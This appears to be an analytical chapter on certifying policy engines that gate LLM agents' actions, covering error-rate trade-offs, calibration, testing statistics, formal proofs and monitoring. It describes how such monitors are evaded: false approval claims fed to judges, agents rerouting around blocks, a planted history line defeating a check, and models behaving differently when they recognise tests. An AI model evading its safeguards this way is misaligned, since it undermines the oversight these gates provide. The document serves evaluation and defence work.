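The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that the engine stops. A lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 emails, of which 20 contain personal data, and the engine has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 10%. It stops 19 of the 20 forbidden emails, but it also blocks 98 permitted ones. An employee who reviews the blocked emails would find that about five out of six were permitted,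 and might soon approve them without reading them.

A licence therefore has to limit both rates. If it limited only misses, an engine that blocked every email would comply.

The information available to judges sets a lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. Combining judges that use the same information cannot beat that limit, but better information can lower it. Ray gave models 123 pairs of identical actions, one instructed by the user and the other by an untrusted source. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than guess which is unauthorised. With the source included, one small model scored 56%, barely better than guessing, and a larger one scored 97%. A test case for a rule that depends on who gave the instruction has to include its source, or it will not measure whether the software can apply the rule.

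### What a calibration guarantee assumes

A licensor can set the threshold by calibration. It collects examples of forbidden emails, has the judge score them, and picks a threshold that few of them fall below. With 99 examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the method that Ray uses puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The miss rate on future forbidden emails will then be at most 5% on average over all the sets of examples the licensor might have collected, but the rate for any particular set can be higher.

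The guarantee depends on the forbidden emails in real use resembling the examples, as if both came from the same pool. It doesn't apply if the shop calibrates with emails that contain card numbers and the agent later leaks medical notes. It also fails if someone disguises a forbidden action. Ray kept the threshold fixed and added a short false claim of approval to the text the judges read. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive.

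Calibration also needs enough examples. With fewer than 19, the method can meet a 5% target only by blocking everything. If an agent takes 20 actions in a task and the licence allows a 5% chance of any miss across them, the simplest approach allows 0.25% for each action and needs at least 399 examples. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids splitting the 5% across actions, but the licensor then has to collect complete tasks that resemble future ones.

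Ray tried calibration with 23 judges on 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Ray used half of the examples for calibration and half for testing, which left so few malicious examples that every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% target for missed malicious instructions. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. The judges saw only the instruction, not the agent's earlier steps, so judges with more context might do better.

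### How blocking changes the agent's next step

All these figures treat each request separately. In use, an agent may give up after a block, try again or find another route. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until they are blocked. One then stops safely, while the other sometimes makes a new forbidden request. Recordings of the two agents running without a gate would look the same, so analyzing them could not show which agent needs more blocking.

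Ray then ran an agent, built on a small open model, on AgentDojo tasks with the gate in place. Each row covers 949 runs:

| Gate | Requests blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Heavy | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The heavy gate clearly worked, but it stopped most of what the agent tried to do. In one group of office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, the heavy gate cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate's effect was small enough to be due to chance.

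Ray also compared 389 matched pairs of runs. With the heavy gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but five succeeded only when it was present. For the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes led the agent to a different attack. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation, since the model did not give exactly the same results each time.

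*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a more extreme case from an experiment with agents that handled transactions for customers. The safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely, because they switched to routes that the safeguards didn't block. The survey warns that this result comes from one study and needs replication. Even so, it gives a licensor a reason to test complete tasks as well as single requests. For example, the shop's engine might pass a test by blocking an attached customer list, but the agent might then paste the list into the body of the email.

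### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a tester picks *n* requests at random from the engine's real work and the engine decides all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%. That rate is close to 3/*n*, and statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of wrong decisions is 0.3%. If the engine handles a million actions a day, it could be making as many as 3,000 wrong decisions a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one wrong decision a day, the engine would have to pass three million tests without an error.

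A random sample may also contain few of the cases that matter most. If one email in 10,000 is forbidden, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and an engine that allows everything would then pass. The licensor therefore needs a separate sample of forbidden emails. If the engine blocks all 1,000 emails in such a sample, the bound on its miss rate is 0.3%. With 100 forbidden emails among the day's million, the engine would miss at most about two a week on average.

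If an engine always makes the same decision on the same request, repeating a test provides no new evidence, so a licensor learns no more from running 1,000 tests a thousand times each than from running each one once.

### One failure in a billion hours

The amount of testing required becomes impractical for systems that must almost never fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most often quoted target for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

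Even testing many copies at once takes too long to confirm a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

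Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer with no previous opinion of a program, after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, that observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or start with strong reasons to trust it.

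A maker's good record is a weak reason to expect its next project to succeed. If a development method has worked in all of *n* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the program and have the versions vote. If two versions each miss one forbidden email in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will miss the same email only once in a million. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than unrelated faults would explain, so a licensor can't multiply their failure rates.

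Finding and fixing faults gets slower as the program improves, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Each repair, and each edit the shop makes to its rules, may also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again after either one.

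Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely in use but run quickly in tests. If a system with the same target receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, is more positive about such methods. It accepts that they won't suit all software and that standards are unlikely to require them, but finds them valuable where they fit.

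A policy engine may be one of those places, because its targets are usually more modest and its decisions are fast. At a thousandth of a second each, three million tests take 50 minutes. Knowing the right answers is harder. A second program can work out whether a payment breaks a cap, but people would have to decide whether each email contains personal data. Reviewing three million emails at ten seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours.

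### Why a conformance suite is not a sample

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests are a representative sample of real use. The people who write a conformance suite choose cases to cover the specification, often with extra tests at the limits of each requirement. They might write 50 tests for damaged log entries, which almost never occur, and none for an ordinary reply that quotes a customer's address. A Baseline claim under Microsoft's scheme is based on 225 tests. Dividing three by 225 gives 1.3%, but the engine's actual failure rate in a particular shop could be much higher or much lower.

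Makers usually see the tests and correct their product until it passes. After that, the product is certain to pass the same tests, no matter how it handles other requests.

Even a good sample from one customer doesn't represent another's data. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert one site's reliability figure into another's. A clinic's emails contain far more personal data than the shop's, so the clinic would need its own sample.

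Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose requests at random. If only one request in a million gets past the engine, a random test will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

A conformance suite has some advantages over a random sample. It can force rare situations, such as a lost connection during a check, that might take years to come up by chance. A failed test also gives the maker a specific problem to fix. A licence could require the suite for the engine and, separately, a random sample of the customer's own traffic to estimate how often the engine and its rules together produce a wrong result. Neither would catch a fault that shows only across many outputs that each look correct, such as the one that made Infineon's certified chips generate weak keys.

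A licensor of policy engines could print on its certificates a narrow statement of what a pass shows, like the one in *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a test framework for AI systems that advise the operators of industrial plants. The framework marks diagnosis and recommended action separately, because a model might diagnose a cooling fault correctly and then recommend a dangerous response. An action that fails any essential check gets no overall score, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for the failure. According to the paper, a verdict shows only that one proposed action passed or failed one version of a plant's profile, not that the model, the profile or the plant is safe.

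### A statistical certificate for AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on failure rates instead of a list of passed tests. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer would then have to show that its system stays below that rate. This separates the political choice of a limit from the measurement of whether a system meets it. Anyone could check the certificate by repeating the test, which doesn't require seeing inside the model.

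For an image classifier, the measurement works roughly as follows:

1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and create many random variations of it within the agreed limits.
2. For each variation, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and if they don't, try to rescale them until they do.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer would become confident enough to count as a failure.
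5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results and add a margin of error.

Levy and Perl illustrate the idea with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three conditions, which are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each condition counts in proportion to how often the car meets it. With invented figures, the budget might look like this:

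| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Failures per billion hours overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The case study describes the procedure but reports no sample size and no measured failure rate. The sample would be enormous. The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. To get a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula requires

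*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The case study also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

The bell curve is meant to give information about failures too rare to observe directly, but scores can fit it well in the middle and badly at the extremes, where the failures are. In one check on text with typing errors, the method's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is excellent accuracy when about 5% of cases fail, but an error of that size would be more than a million times larger than a failure limit of one in a billion.

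Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these limitations. When text contains typing errors, language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the method then can't give a formal guarantee. Random variations may miss a narrow but catastrophic fault. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Attackers can write directly to the shop's email agent, so the certificate would leave out much of what a buyer would want to know about it. The method is more promising for modest failure limits, such as one in 1,000, and for natural disturbances such as glare.

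### Products that recognise the test

Even a representative sample can't show how a product behaves in normal use if the product behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, so more laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

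Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, found the excess emissions by driving three diesel vehicles on a variety of road routes with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired the university for the work. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The existing checks on cars in use had not revealed a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, 16 months after the date of the researchers' report.

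The maker of a policy engine could cheat in the same way by adding a line of code that applies the strict rules whenever an email goes to one of the test suite's made-up addresses. A reviewer who reads the code has a fair chance of finding that line, and DO-178C's tracing from code back to requirements should also expose it.

A trained model has no such line of code. It could learn to treat artificial-looking scenarios differently without anyone intending it, for example because tests tend to use invented companies and unusually tidy requests. For the tester, the effect would be the same as with Volkswagen's deliberate cheating. If the judge that looks for personal data is stricter with artificial-looking emails, its miss rate will be lower in the test than in real use.

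The agent's own model can distort a test too. If it recognises the test and makes no forbidden requests, the engine has nothing to block, and the clean result is little evidence that the engine works. Testers can avoid this by sending forbidden requests straight to the engine. An engine with fixed rules will treat these requests the same way whether or not the model has noticed the test. But this doesn't show how the agent reacts to being blocked, so the licensor still needs to test the agent on complete tasks, in scenarios as close to real work as possible.

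### Secret tests, proof and monitoring

Keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder for a maker to prepare for particular cases. If an engine passes every public test but only 80% of the secret ones, the maker has probably tuned it to the public suite. But a company that fails a secret test needs to see it before it can fix the fault or argue that the test is wrong, and then the test is no longer secret. New tests also don't help if they look as artificial as the old ones. Copies of real requests would be harder to recognise as tests, but the shop's emails contain customer data that it may not be free to share.

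A formal proof can show that an engine follows its rules for every possible request, not just a tested sample. It doesn't show that the rules are adequate. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules, such as one requiring approval before a payment, and applied them to recordings of agents. On 483 recorded attacks, a formally verified monitor flagged the same 347 as two other monitors. The proof increased confidence in the monitor but didn't help it catch the other 136 attacks, which the rules didn't cover.

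On recordings from AgentDojo, the same rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. Kekatos and colleagues got better results from rules that used more of the agent's history, such as where it had found a supplier's bank details. But an engine needs trustworthy records as well as correct code, because an attacker could fake that history. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking the bank details to the lookup that had actually produced them closed this gap.

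Someone also has to turn the shop's intentions into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only about 25% to 34% of AI translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning. A proof can't reveal a mistranslation because it starts from the translated rule. Similarly, better proof that the 737 MAX's software matched its requirements would not have corrected those requirements.

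Monitoring in use can find mistakes that nobody anticipated, as the road tests did with Volkswagen. The shop could have people read a random sample of the emails that its engine allowed. The sample would be representative, and the software couldn't detect which emails would be picked, but the sample would still be too small to rule out rare misses. If people read 3,000 emails a month and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of allowed emails that are forbidden would be 0.1%, or 30,000 a month for an engine that allows 30 million.

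Incident reports cost less, but people rarely report misses, so a month without reports could mean either that the engine worked or that nobody checked for misses. Ending the licence after a certain number of reported misses would also give the shop a reason not to check. The licensor could instead penalise the shop for hiding a miss, and let it keep the licence if it reports the miss promptly and fixes the rule.
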